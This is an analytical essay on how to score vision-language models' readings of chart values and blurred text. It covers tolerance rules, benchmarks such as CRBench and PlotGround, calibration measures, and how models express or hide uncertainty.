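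Someone who places the top of every bar two pixels too high is off by half a unit each time. With a 5% tolerance, this reader passes only on bars of 10 or more, though they read every bar equally well. The same reader would score lower on a test with many short bars.

A relative error cannot be calculated when the true value is zero, because the formula divides by the true value. Soarez and colleagues avoid this by never letting the denominator fall below a hundred-millionth, but a reading of a true zero may then be off by only half a billionth. A reading of 0.1 is therefore marked wrong, even though it is less than half a pixel from the baseline.

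Questions about differences have a similar problem. If two bars are at 47 and 45, the correct difference is 2, so a 5% tolerance is 0.1 units. A reader who reads the first bar half a unit too high and the second correctly will answer 2.5, which is 25% off.

The 5% rule is far too loose on an axis that starts well above zero. If the axis runs from 980 to 1,000, it is only 20 units long, but 5% of any value on it is at least 49 units, so any reading on the axis would be marked correct. A 2% tolerance is hardly better, since a model that always answered 990 would never be more than about 1% off.

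Years are an extreme case, because a 5% tolerance would accept an answer about a century away from 2010. Requiring an exact match fixes the problem for years but not for other scales with an arbitrary zero. A reading of a mark at 1°C may be off by 0.05°C. If the axis is relabelled in Fahrenheit, the same mark is at 33.8°F and the reading may be off by 1.69°F, or 0.94°C, which is almost 19 times as much even though the mark hasn't moved.

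Some readings also pass the rule without any estimation. Suppose the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a model always reports the nearest gridline. With gridlines every 20 units, about 25% of its readings would pass at a 5% tolerance and 10% at a 2% tolerance. With gridlines every 10 units, half would pass at 5%.

### CRBench and the 2% tolerance

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* uses a stricter limit. It introduces CRBench, a benchmark of 2,453 questions that ask for values from unlabelled charts, covering seven chart types and 38 topics. For 2,101 questions, the researchers generated the charts from plotting code, so they had the exact values. The other 352 questions are about real charts, mostly from the data providers Statista and Our World in Data. For these, a model proposed each question and answer, and annotators checked the answer by estimating the value themselves.

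The researchers set the tolerance at 2% because, they report, human estimates in an empirical study consistently fell within 2% of the true value. Yet people scored only 78.64% on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of answers within 2%. The models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. A combination chart puts two kinds of mark, such as bars and a line, in one plot.

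| Chart type | People | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic line | 93.71 | 86.42 | 71.19 | 25.17 |
| Synthetic bar | 90.10 | 84.08 | 70.11 | 22.35 |
| Synthetic radar | 83.97 | 26.92 | 11.54 | 12.82 |
| Synthetic scatter | 77.90 | 66.08 | 59.96 | 25.82 |
| Synthetic combination | 77.27 | 71.03 | 55.50 | 19.90 |
| Synthetic box plot | 74.72 | 72.53 | 72.53 | 32.97 |
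| Synthetic area | 56.70 | 28.05 | 32.93 | 15.24 |
| Real bar | 80.36 | 63.39 | 53.57 | 15.18 |
| Real line | 65.22 | 60.87 | 46.96 | 26.96 |
| Real combination | 52.00 | 47.20 | 37.60 | 16.80 |
| **Overall** | **78.64** | **66.25** | **55.32** | **21.69** |

Older chart-specific models scored lower overall than Qwen and Gemini, from 5.01% to 35.83%. The researchers trained a model, ChartReasoner-7B, which scored 67.06% when it wrote out its reasoning. That score is hard to compare with the others because the paper's appendix describes choosing training examples from CRBench itself.

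The human scores don't fit the reason for the threshold. If people's estimates consistently fell within 2%, they should score close to 100%. Instead, they missed about one synthetic bar in ten and nearly half of the values on real combination charts. The 2% may describe a typical reading of an easy chart, but people don't reliably meet it.

Some answers on real charts may be marked wrong because the reference answers are themselves read off the chart. Suppose the true value is 47, the annotator records 46.5, and a second person reads 47.5. Each reading is off by about 1%, but the two differ by 2.2%, so the second person's answer is marked wrong. This could partly explain why people scored 28 points lower on real line charts than on synthetic ones, though the real charts may also be harder to read.

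The 2% rule has the same problem with short bars as the 5% rule. Rounding to whole pixels can shift a bar on the example axis by up to 0.125 units. For any bar below 6.25 units, that shift can exceed 2% of the bar's value, so even a perfect reading of the pixels can be marked wrong.

A model's score on CRBench therefore means little without the human score for the same type of chart. On real combination charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.8 points below people, a difference of about six questions. Most of its failures there could be due to the threshold or the reference answers rather than a poor grasp of charts. On radar charts, the model scored 57 points below people. The threshold can't explain that gap, because people met the threshold 84% of the time.

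A pass rate also doesn't show how far off the failures were. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much lower average error than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ExChart-Bench, but Qwen got more answers within the tolerance on CRBench. This would make sense if Qwen is often very accurate and occasionally very wrong, but the two tests use different charts and tasks, so the comparison may not mean much.

### What a 2% limit measures

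Better evidence about the 2% comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, who wrote 1,119 questions about figures in 1,066 biology preprints. The preprints' authors had published the data behind the figures, so the reference answers come from tables and not from anyone's reading. Sixteen models saw each complete figure, with its longer side reduced to at most 1,600 pixels, and gave a number for every question. These are the results for five of them:

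| Model | Within 2% | Between 2% and 5% off | More than 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7% | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.2% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.2% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.3% | 17.7% | 53.0% |

Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% hardly changes the ranking of the 16 models, so either works for choosing between them. It has a much larger effect on the share of readings marked wrong, which more than doubles for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models.

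People checked all 1,205 candidate questions with WebPlotDigitizer. They flagged a question if their measurement differed from the reference by more than 2%, if they couldn't tell which mark the question meant, or if the figure was unreadable. They flagged 131, so at least 89% of their measurements were within 2%. This suggests that 2% is a fair standard for someone measuring with software. But the charts were easier than average, because Zhang and colleagues preferred large, uncrowded marks and had already discarded questions on which a model's reading differed greatly from the reference.

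A reading made by eye needs a looser limit than a careful measurement. Cleveland and McGill found that people who judge by eye are typically off by two or more percentage points even in the simplest comparisons. Many of their readings would fail a 2% limit, but that limit might be right for a model that can enlarge the image and count pixels.

### Other ways to set the limit

A tolerance can be a share of the axis, a share of the gap between gridlines, or a number of pixels, instead of a share of the value. The table applies an example of each to the bar of 47 and to a point at 47 on a logarithmic axis. The logarithmic axis runs from 1 to 10,000 over 400 pixels, with gridlines 100 pixels apart at each power of ten.

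| Tolerance | Accepted for the bar of 47 | Accepted on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the value | 44.65–49.35 | 44.65–49.35 |
| 1% of the axis length | 46–48 | 42.9–51.5 |
| One-tenth of the gap between gridlines | 45–49 | 37.3–59.2 |
| Five pixels | 45.75–48.25 | 41.9–52.7 |

On a logarithmic axis, the scorer has to measure error as distance along the axis, not in units. Otherwise, 1% of the range would be 100 units, and for a point at 47, every reading up to 147 would pass. A relative tolerance is consistent on such an axis, because 5% is about two pixels wherever the point is, but two pixels is very little. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that read 252.59 as 300, which looks close on the chart but is 19% off. On the axis used here, that reading would be about seven and a half pixels from the right place, a distance of less than two units on the linear axis.

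Setting the limit as *a share of the axis length* solves most of the problems above. If the limit is 1% and the axis is 100 units long, readings of bars at 0, 4 and 90 may all be off by one unit. On the axis from 980 to 1,000, the limit is 0.2 units. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect which readings are marked wrong. ExChart-Bench comes close to this by dividing each error by the largest value in the chart, but that only works if the axis starts near zero. On the axis from 980 to 1,000, it would be as lenient as the ordinary relative error. A share of the axis also ignores the size of the image, so on a chart 40 pixels tall, a 1% limit is less than half a pixel.

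Setting the tolerance as *a share of the gap between gridlines* fits the way people interpolate, but it makes the scoring depend on how many gridlines the designer draws. If a designer adds lines every five units to the example chart, the tolerance falls from two units to half a unit, even though the bar hasn't changed. This tolerance is also too generous for a bar that ends exactly on a gridline, because a reader should get that value right.

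A tolerance set in pixels most closely matches the precision the image can support. Nobody can read a value more precisely than the drawing software placed it, so a tolerance below half a pixel is never fair. The scorer needs to know where the axis begins and ends in the image, which is easy with charts made from code but takes manual work with real ones. The scorer also needs to specify which version of the image the pixels refer to, since a developer may shrink a chart before the model sees it. On a very large chart, a tolerance of five pixels may be finer than anyone would read by eye.

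The simplest workable rule probably combines two of these and allows an error of up to 1% of the axis length or two pixels, whichever is larger. The exact numbers are debatable. On the example chart, the limit would be one unit for every bar, and on a 40-pixel chart it would be five units.

Such a rule is fair to the reader but not always enough for the user. A bar of 4 read as 5 would pass, but anyone who then divided the bar of 47 by that reading would get 9.4 instead of 11.75. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about ratios and other quantities that people calculate from readings. A relative tolerance suits someone who needs ratios, but the image may not contain the detail that person needs, and a failing mark would then reflect the chart's limits more than the model's ability.

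#### Several levels at once

A scorer can also use several limits instead of one. *StructChart* (2023) converts each chart into triplets, each with two labels and a value, and compares them with the reference at three levels. The strict level requires identical labels and values. The middle level allows two character edits in the labels and a 5% error in the value, and the loosest allows five edits and 10%. For the bar of 47, the strict level accepts only 47, the middle level accepts 44.65 to 49.35, and the loosest accepts 42.3 to 51.7.

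The score for a chart is the number of matched triplets divided by the number of distinct triplets across the two tables. If a model reads ten bars and gets nine right, the score is 9 / (10 + 10 − 9), or 0.82. *Visual Self-Refine* (2026) still uses this measure, counting a chart as correct if its score reaches a cut-off and averaging the results over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95.

Graded levels show whether a model's errors are small or large, which a single pass rate doesn't, but these particular levels are less convincing. The strict level requires an exact value, which can't be read from an unlabelled chart. The middle level accepts "2009" as a match for "2015" because the labels differ by only two characters, so a value from the wrong year can pass if it is close to the correct one.

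*ChartX & ChartVLM* (2024) loosens the value limits to 10%, 30% and 50% for chart types classed as difficult, including radar, area and bubble charts. At the 50% limit, a radar value of 47 could be read as anything from 23.5 to 70.5. Human accuracy in CRBench varies enough between chart types to make different limits reasonable in principle. But people read 84% of the radar values there to within 2%, so a 50% margin is far wider than human difficulty with these charts would justify.

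#### A limit taken from human readings

The most direct way to set the tolerance is to have several people read the same chart and accept any model reading within their normal spread. Suppose careful readers of the bar of 47 err high as often as low, and 95% of them come within 1.2 units of the true value. The tolerance would then be 45.8 to 48.2. On the logarithmic axis, errors of the same size in pixels would give a tolerance of about 42.1 to 52.5.

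Setting the limit from measured human readings, rather than from a claim about human accuracy, would automatically adjust it for small images, sparse ticks and awkward chart types. Measurement matters because a limit wide enough to include 95% of human readings of CRBench's real combination charts would have to be wider than 2%, and probably much wider.

Basing the limit on human readings takes a lot of work, because each type of chart needs many of them. Someone must also decide how long the readers have, whether they may use software, and what to do with gross errors. If one person in twenty reads the wrong bar, a limit that covers every answer would also accept that bar's value. Because people share some biases, the limit should be centred on the true value, where that is known, rather than on the average human reading.

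### Inaccurate estimate or hallucination?

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* calls models' failures on unlabelled charts hallucinations. One of its examples shows two answers for Canada's share of renewable energy, 28% and 27%. If 27% is correct, 28% has a relative error of 3.7%, which is wrong under CRBench's rule and right under ChartQA's. The same answer would then be a hallucination in one benchmark and a correct reading in the other, which would be odd. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol hallucinates in either 12.5% or 26.2% of its answers to Zhang and colleagues' questions, depending on the tolerance.

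There is still a case for using one label, because the cause of a wrong number makes no difference to the user, as with the invoice. A single tolerance is also easy to apply, while judging causes takes time and invites disagreement. These are good reasons to mark every out-of-tolerance reading wrong, but weaker reasons to call it a hallucination, because that word implies that the image doesn't support the reading. The bar clearly gives some support to 50, even though 50 is 6.4% off, and none to 85.

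The size of an error helps to distinguish an imprecise reading from a mismatch between the chart and its source table. When Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, they had a model read each chart value and dropped the question if the reading differed from the table by at least 15%, three times the tolerance. They took a gap that large as a sign that the chart and table might not belong together, and attributed smaller gaps to imprecise reading.

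Distance along the axis is a better measure than a 15% cut-off, which has the same weaknesses as any relative limit. The cut-off would flag the reading of 300 on the logarithmic axis and a bar of 4 read as 5, though both look like ordinary estimates. It would never flag a reading on the axis from 980 to 1,000.

Size alone is not enough, because a model can read the wrong bar and still land close to the right value. A rater with the image can check whether something on the chart explains the answer. The table assumes that the next bar stands at 62 and that no mark is near 85:

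| Reading of 47 | Distance from the top of the bar | Likely explanation | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.25 | 5 pixels | The model placed the top slightly too high | Estimate, probably acceptable |
| 50 | 12 pixels | The model rounded the value | Inaccurate estimate |
| 62 | 60 pixels | The model read the next bar | Misreading |
| 67 | 80 pixels | The model took one gridline for another | Misreading |
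| 85 | 152 pixels | Nothing on the chart explains it | Hallucination |

The labels follow the distinction between misread and invented text. A model that reports 62 has read a real bar, but the wrong one. This is a serious error, perhaps more serious than rounding to 50. Fixing it means helping the model find the right mark, whereas correcting the 50 requires improving its interpolation.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, 16 models read a bar with a value of 4.99 on an axis whose last label was 4. The bar clearly extended past that label, but eight models answered exactly 4. Three answered 5, and the other answers included 20, 30 and 40. The image contradicts an answer of 4, so a strict rater could call it a hallucination. But 4 is the nearest label, so a very coarse estimate is an adequate explanation. No estimate from that axis could produce 40. The model may have lost a decimal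 point or misread the scale, but if the rater can find no such explanation, it is fair to call the answer a hallucination.

There is some evidence that small and gross errors are separate. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the full text and figures of each paper, along with tools to crop images and measure pixels. It answered 90.0% of 500 questions to within 5%, and the median error of those answers was 0.39%. One answer in ten was off by more than 5%, far more than one would expect if all the errors came from slightly imprecise measurement. Short bars and logarithmic axes may account for some of these. Others had nothing to do with reading a chart, since the model still missed 2.6% of the questions when it had the source tables instead of the figures.

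If a chart is drawn from code, a researcher could test why the model answered 50 by redrawing the chart with the bar at 30 and asking again. If the answer drops to about 32, the model is estimating from the bar but reading too high. If it stays at 50, the answer did not come from the bar. This is the chart equivalent of measuring how much a transcription depends on the image, and it would also catch a model that gives the right answer without using the bar.

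A rater should also check that the reference answer matches the picture. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that apparently disagreed with their own published data. In one, the published value was 8.28, but the bar ended at about 7.7. A reading of 7.7 is 7% off the published value and fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure in all eight cases, so the error was in the image, as with the altered Xerox copies.

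## Do models say when they are unsure of a reading?

A model can express doubt about a reading in at least seven ways. The examples use the invoice total whose blurred digit is probably a 3, and the chart bar with a value of 47, between the gridlines for 40 and 60.

| Form | Invoice total | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "The total is probably 1,438.50" | "The bar is at about 47" |
| Confidence figure | "1,438.50 (60% confident)" | "47 (90% confident of being within one unit)" |
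| Range | "Between 1,438.50 and 1,488.50" | "46 to 48" |
| List of candidates | "1,438.50, 1,488.50 or 1,458.50" | "47, or 62 if you mean the next bar" |
| Tag on one character | 1,4[3?]8.50 | "47, last digit uncertain" |
| Placeholder | 1,4[.]8.50 | "[no value printed]" |
| Refusal | "I can't read the total" | "The chart doesn't give this value" |

A model can express uncertainty about the bar's value as a range. For the invoice, a list of candidates is more suitable because the blurred digit allows only three totals. A list would help with the bar only if the model were unsure which bar to read. A confidence figure for the bar needs a tolerance, because the chance that the value is exactly 47 is close to zero. A placeholder and a refusal are both abstentions, but a placeholder leaves out only the blurred digit of the total, while a refusal also leaves out seven legible characters.

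### How to check a confidence figure

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred readings a confidence of 60%, about 60 will be correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

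ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model transcribes 20 invoice totals, ten sharp and ten blurred. It gets all the sharp ones and six of the blurred ones right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The table compares four ways the model might state its confidence. The table also gives a second measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance level.

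| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every total | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 90% on every total | 10 points | 0.50 |
| 100% on sharp totals, 60% on blurred ones | 0 points | 0.81 |
| 95% on sharp totals, 80% on blurred ones | 12.5 points | 0.81 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a bookkeeper decide which totals to check. The last model is the worst calibrated of the four, yet it gives its lower figures to the ten invoices that need checking. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated doubt is informative.

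Even the third model can't reach an AUROC of 1, because it can't distinguish its six correct readings of blurred digits from its four wrong ones. If the image is too blurred to determine the digit, the best the model can do is give 60% confidence for all ten.

### Stated confidence on damaged images

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested whether models lower their confidence as an image gets worse. They put 36 fairly easy and 29 deliberately difficult questions about photographs to GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. They then repeated the questions after adding random noise, blur or JPEG compression to the photographs, each at five levels of severity. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, including those from a counting task.

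On the easy questions, every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every level of damage. As the damage increased, accuracy fell slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable. Calibration error rose clearly with noise but only a little with blur and compression. On the difficult questions, calibration error rose with all three types of damage.

In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. In another example, Claude's stated confidence fell as a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, but it never went below 60%, even when Claude placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy.

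GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error, but it also refused far more of the difficult questions than the easy ones. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals when calculating both accuracy and calibration, so a model that refuses the questions it handles worst will look better calibrated on the rest. The three models tested are now old, and most of the questions were about objects and places, not text.

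A newer study, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model's stated confidence may have little to do with its answer. The researchers had two models solve maths problems with images. Each model described the image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one of these parts with a different version and measured how far the probabilities of the eleven possible confidence scores shifted.

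In 58% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the set of problems, replacing the answer barely changed Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence. Replacing the description of the image barely changed it in about 40% of comparisons, but the model still had the image and may have ignored a poor description. It is harder to explain why confidence in an answer should stay the same when the answer is different.

The second model was a version of the first that had gone through extra training in calibration, and its confidence was *less* responsive. It barely changed in 78% to 89% of comparisons with a different answer and in 82% to 90% of those with a different description. The training method, from *VL-Calibration* (2026), has the model state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. The overall figure is their harmonic mean:

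overall confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

Separate figures would help a reader of an invoice tell a blurred digit from doubtful arithmetic. But the formula tends to make the overall figure too high. If a model is 60% confident of the digit and 95% confident of a calculation that depends on it, the formula gives 74%. If both steps must be right and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is 57%.

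Yang and colleagues also measured confidence just before phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the models' reasoning, and again at the end of the same sentence. Confidence changed by at most two percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the retrained one, and neither model showed a consistent fall. A model could therefore write "wait, this may be an 8" in its reasoning and still report a confidence of 9 out of 10. Nobody has shown that the same happens with blurred digits, but a rater shouldn't assume that a hedge and a confidence figure reflect the same doubt.

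### When do models decline to answer?

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests much more recent models, many of which often refuse to answer when the image is poor. The benchmark uses photographs that blind people took so they could ask a question about them. Annotators had already recorded why different people gave different answers to each question. The researchers used these records to select 150 questions where the image was at fault, for example because of blur or bad lighting, and 150 clear ones for comparison.

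Gemma 4 12B declined to answer 71% of the questions with poor images, Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and InternVL3.5-8B only 8%. None of the nine models refused more than 3% of the questions with clear images. So most of these models respond to image quality, but the right refusal rate is unknown because some of the poor photographs may still have shown enough to answer. Refusal rates on the poor images varied between models about as widely as the rates at which models admitted doubt about hidden chart labels in Oamen and colleagues' study.

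The wording of the request also affects how often models refuse. When Wang and colleagues told four of the models to answer briefly, refusal rates on poor images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. People who want a clean transcription often ask for only the text, which probably has a similar effect.

Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that simply telling models to abstain when uncertain worked almost perfectly in several tests with natural images. It did not work for classifying galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise what they didn't know.

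Text may be another difficult case, at least for small models. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B on OCRBench v2, a large set of questions about text in photographs and documents, and instructed them to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Only about 42% of Qwen's answers were right, yet its scores imply that it almost never said "I don't know". Gemma said it for roughly 6% of the questions. About 95% of those abstentions were justified, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

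### Signs of error inside the model

A model that states no doubt may still contain information about which of its answers are wrong. The simplest information to check is the probability the model calculates for each token, the small pieces of text that make up its answer. A low average probability may indicate an unreliable reading.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared this average with stated confidence. He asked two small models to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. He then repeated the test with six kinds of damage at three strengths. One of the models, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence figure at all. The other, Qwen2-VL-2B, gave an average of 87% to 90% in every condition:

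| Damage | Correct answers | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first four rows are each based on 7 to 13 wrong answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is large. It disappears in severe low light, where accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, though stated confidence still averaged 87% and output probability had hardly fallen. Blur and low resolution left most dishes recognisable, but they could easily make a digit unreadable. Severe low light may therefore be the better comparison for a badly blurred number. If so, output probability would fail to signal errors when readers most need it to.

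Yao and colleagues looked further inside the model, in a test on text. Each of a model's layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded these numbers while the model answered questions, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from them whether the answer was right. They trained one probe for each layer, picked the five that did best on a separate set of questions, and took a majority vote of their predictions.

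The table shows how often each method kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one on OCRBench v2. The first row follows from the models' error rates.

| Basis for the decision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | about 56% | about 60% |
| Confidence the model states, from 1 to 5 | 59.2% | 43.6% |
| Output probability | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 67.7% | 74.3% |
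| A model trained to judge the answers | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| Probes on internal states | 78.9% | 79.7% |

Stated confidence was barely better than always abstaining for Qwen and much worse for Gemma. The probes beat output probability by 10 to 12 percentage points. On three of the four datasets, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the final layers, where the model produces its output.

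The results indicate that the model's internal states contain information that predicts errors, and that its answers mostly fail to express it. They don't establish that the model knows it has misread the text and doesn't say so. A probe learns from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, and the model had no such marks to learn from. The probe might also be responding to small print or an awkward question, which predict errors without amounting to doubt about a particular character. Probes also don't always work well on data they weren't trained on. Those that Yao and colleagues trained for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision only 54% of the time on the other datasets, compared with 68% for agreement among repeated answers.

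A reading of "1,438.50" given without a caveat is therefore poor evidence to a rater that the model had no sign of trouble. Developers could get models to give some of the missing warnings, because the information needed for them is already there.

Scores of this kind can also detect a poor image without detecting a misreading. Wang and colleagues tested several, including semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. If ten attempts at the blurred total gave 1,438.50 six times, 1,488.50 three times and 1,458.50 once, the score would be high. Ten identical answers would score zero. Semantic entropy separated questions with poor images from questions with clear ones with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

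Predicting errors was harder. In a separate test with computer-drawn shapes, Wang and colleagues damaged the image or altered the question and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. The rise in uncertainty scores after the alteration identified these answers with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The scores on the altered inputs themselves did somewhat better, at 0.69. On invoices, a score that responds only to blur would flag every blurred total, including the six in ten that the model read correctly.

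Answer length sometimes identified poor images better than semantic entropy did. For Gemma 4 12B, length had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. This happened mainly with models that often refused to answer about poor images, so length may only have reflected the refusals. A developer who tests a new uncertainty score should check that it does more than detect refusals.

### Marking suspect characters

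Conventional OCR programs were already displaying their internal doubt in the 1990s. The Information Science Research Institute (ISRI) at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran yearly tests of such programs. Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, describe two kinds of mark. A program printed a reject character, ~, where it could not recognise a character, and put a suspect marker, ^, before a character it had recognised with low confidence. They give this example:

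`This sentenc~ conta^lns reject charact~rs an^d suspect markars.`

The two rejects and the "l" in "contains" are the sentence's three marked errors. The second "a" in "markars" is an unmarked error. The "d" in "and" has a false mark, because the program read it correctly. In the terms used above, a reject is a placeholder and a suspect marker is a tag on one character.

Rice and colleagues scored the marks by how much work they saved a human editor. Their measure, marked character efficiency, assumes that the editor looks only at marked characters and corrects the wrong ones, starting with the rejects and going on to the most doubtful of the suspects. The curve of text accuracy against the number of marks checked climbs steeply at first, then flattens as more of the marks turn out to be on correct characters.

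An editor could correct 20% to 45% of the errors by checking just 0.5% of the characters. On a page of 2,000 characters with 20 errors, the editor would check ten characters and fix between four and nine errors.

For transcription, this measure has an advantage over ECE and AUROC because it directly shows which characters someone should check against the scan. It also discourages marking everything, since false marks waste the editor's time. But it counts all errors equally, so fixing a comma raises the curve as much as fixing a digit in a total. The programs were less accurate on digits than on lowercase letters, and digits made up only 1% to 6% of the text. The test also left out text that people could not read, so it doesn't show how well the programs marked the worst damage.

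A vision-language model's transcription usually has no such marks unless someone has asked for them or trained the model to add them. In principle, software could add them afterwards by marking every character whose output probability falls below some limit. It might mark the blurred total as 1,4^38.50, which would be more useful to a bookkeeper than a single confidence figure for the whole invoice.

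### Ranges, decimals and the nearest tick

No published study seems to have measured how often models give a range for an unlabelled bar, or how often they report more decimals than the image supports. Most benchmarks would not reveal either, because they are scored on whether a single number is close enough to the correct value. *ChartQAPro*, by Masry and colleagues, uses a 5% margin.

An over-precise reading is easy to recognise once the scale is known. One pixel on the example chart is a quarter of a unit, so a reading of 47.13 for the bar implies a precision 25 times finer than a pixel. The reading is close, only 0.13 units off, but no one could read the second decimal from the chart.

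The closest evidence on ranges comes from Borszukovszki and colleagues' counting task. They asked the same three models 13 questions, such as how many birds a photograph showed. Each answer had to include a range that the model was 95% confident contained the true number. In most conditions, the ranges contained it less than 25% of the time, even when the images were undamaged. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but their ranges were too narrow.

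If models behave the same way with charts, a model might read a bar as 48 and give a range of 47.8 to 48.2 when the true value is 47. This is only a guess about current systems, because the models tested were old, the questions were few, and counting birds differs from finding the top of a bar.

Some developers are in effect training models to estimate less. In *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models*, Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a separate expert model for text and charts, then had it review its own successes and failures and condense the lessons into written instructions. They gave the instructions to the expert and trained a general model to match its output. One instruction for charts is to use the nearest labelled gridline or tick and "not estimate between lines".

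For the bar of 47, the rule gives 40, which is 15% too low. If bar heights are evenly spread between gridlines 20 units apart, readings will be off by five units on average and by up to ten. A reader who interpolates and misplaces the top of the bar by five pixels is off by 1.25 units. The rule also distorts comparisons, since bars of 33 and 47 both become 40, while bars of 47 and 51 become 40 and 60.

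The rule prevents unsupported decimals and gives the right value when a bar ends exactly on a gridline. It is the correct way to read an axis of years or categories, where nothing lies between the ticks. It adds little error when the gridlines are close together, and it could help a model whose interpolation is less accurate than rounding.

Xiong and colleagues report that the full set of instructions raised the smaller expert's score on ChartQA from 90.36% to 91.28%. This gain is weak evidence about the effect of the rule on ticks, because the instructions also cover several other matters, such as checking which of two axes a series belongs to. Most ChartQA charts also print their values, so a model seldom needs to estimate.

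The rule also gives the reader no sign of doubt. A reading of "40" looks as exact as 47.13, though the first is rounded and the second is an estimate. For the bar, "between 40 and 60, closer to 40" would also avoid a precise estimate, and unlike "40" it would be true. Similarly, the instructions for text require the model to keep faint text when it is unsure whether the text is real, but don't require it to mark that text as doubtful.

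## How should a rater judge a reading that comes with a hedge or a range?

Suppose the true height of a bar is 47 and a model answers "about 50", which is 6.4% too high. A rater who only checks whether the number falls within a fixed tolerance ignores the word "about". That rater will accept the answer if the tolerance is 10% and mark it wrong if the tolerance is 2%, and will call it a hallucination in the second case if every wrong answer gets that label.

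Here are four answers a model might give for the same bar:

| Answer | With a 2% tolerance | With a 10% tolerance | Does the answer, as worded, allow for 47? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "47.3" | Right | Right | Not if the reader takes it as exact |
| "about 50" | Wrong | Right | Depends on how far "about" stretches |
| "45 to 50" | Depends on which number the rater checks | Right | Yes |
| "cannot be read exactly" | No number to check | No number to check | Yes, along with every other value |

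The reading of 47.3 is ten times closer to the truth than 50, but someone who takes 47.3 literally will believe the bar is not at 47. The range has no single number to compare with the reference answer. Its midpoint, 47.5, is 1.1% off and passes with a 2% tolerance, while its ends, 45 and 50, are 4.3% and 6.4% off and fail. The last answer is true of any unlabelled chart, but it leaves out everything this chart shows.

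A rater's tolerance and a model's hedge both allow for some distance between the number and the true value. A rater who applies both can be far too generous. If "about 50" covers 46.5 to 53.5, and the rater then allows a further 10%, the answer passes for any true value from about 42 to 59. A rater who ignores the hedge makes the opposite mistake, because an estimate then gets the same mark with or without the hedge.

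### What "about 50" claims

Linguists have studied approximate numbers mostly to explain why round numbers sound approximate. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts with a Swiss road sign announcing a stop sign in 103 metres, which visitors find absurdly exact, though they would see nothing odd in a sign that said 100 metres.

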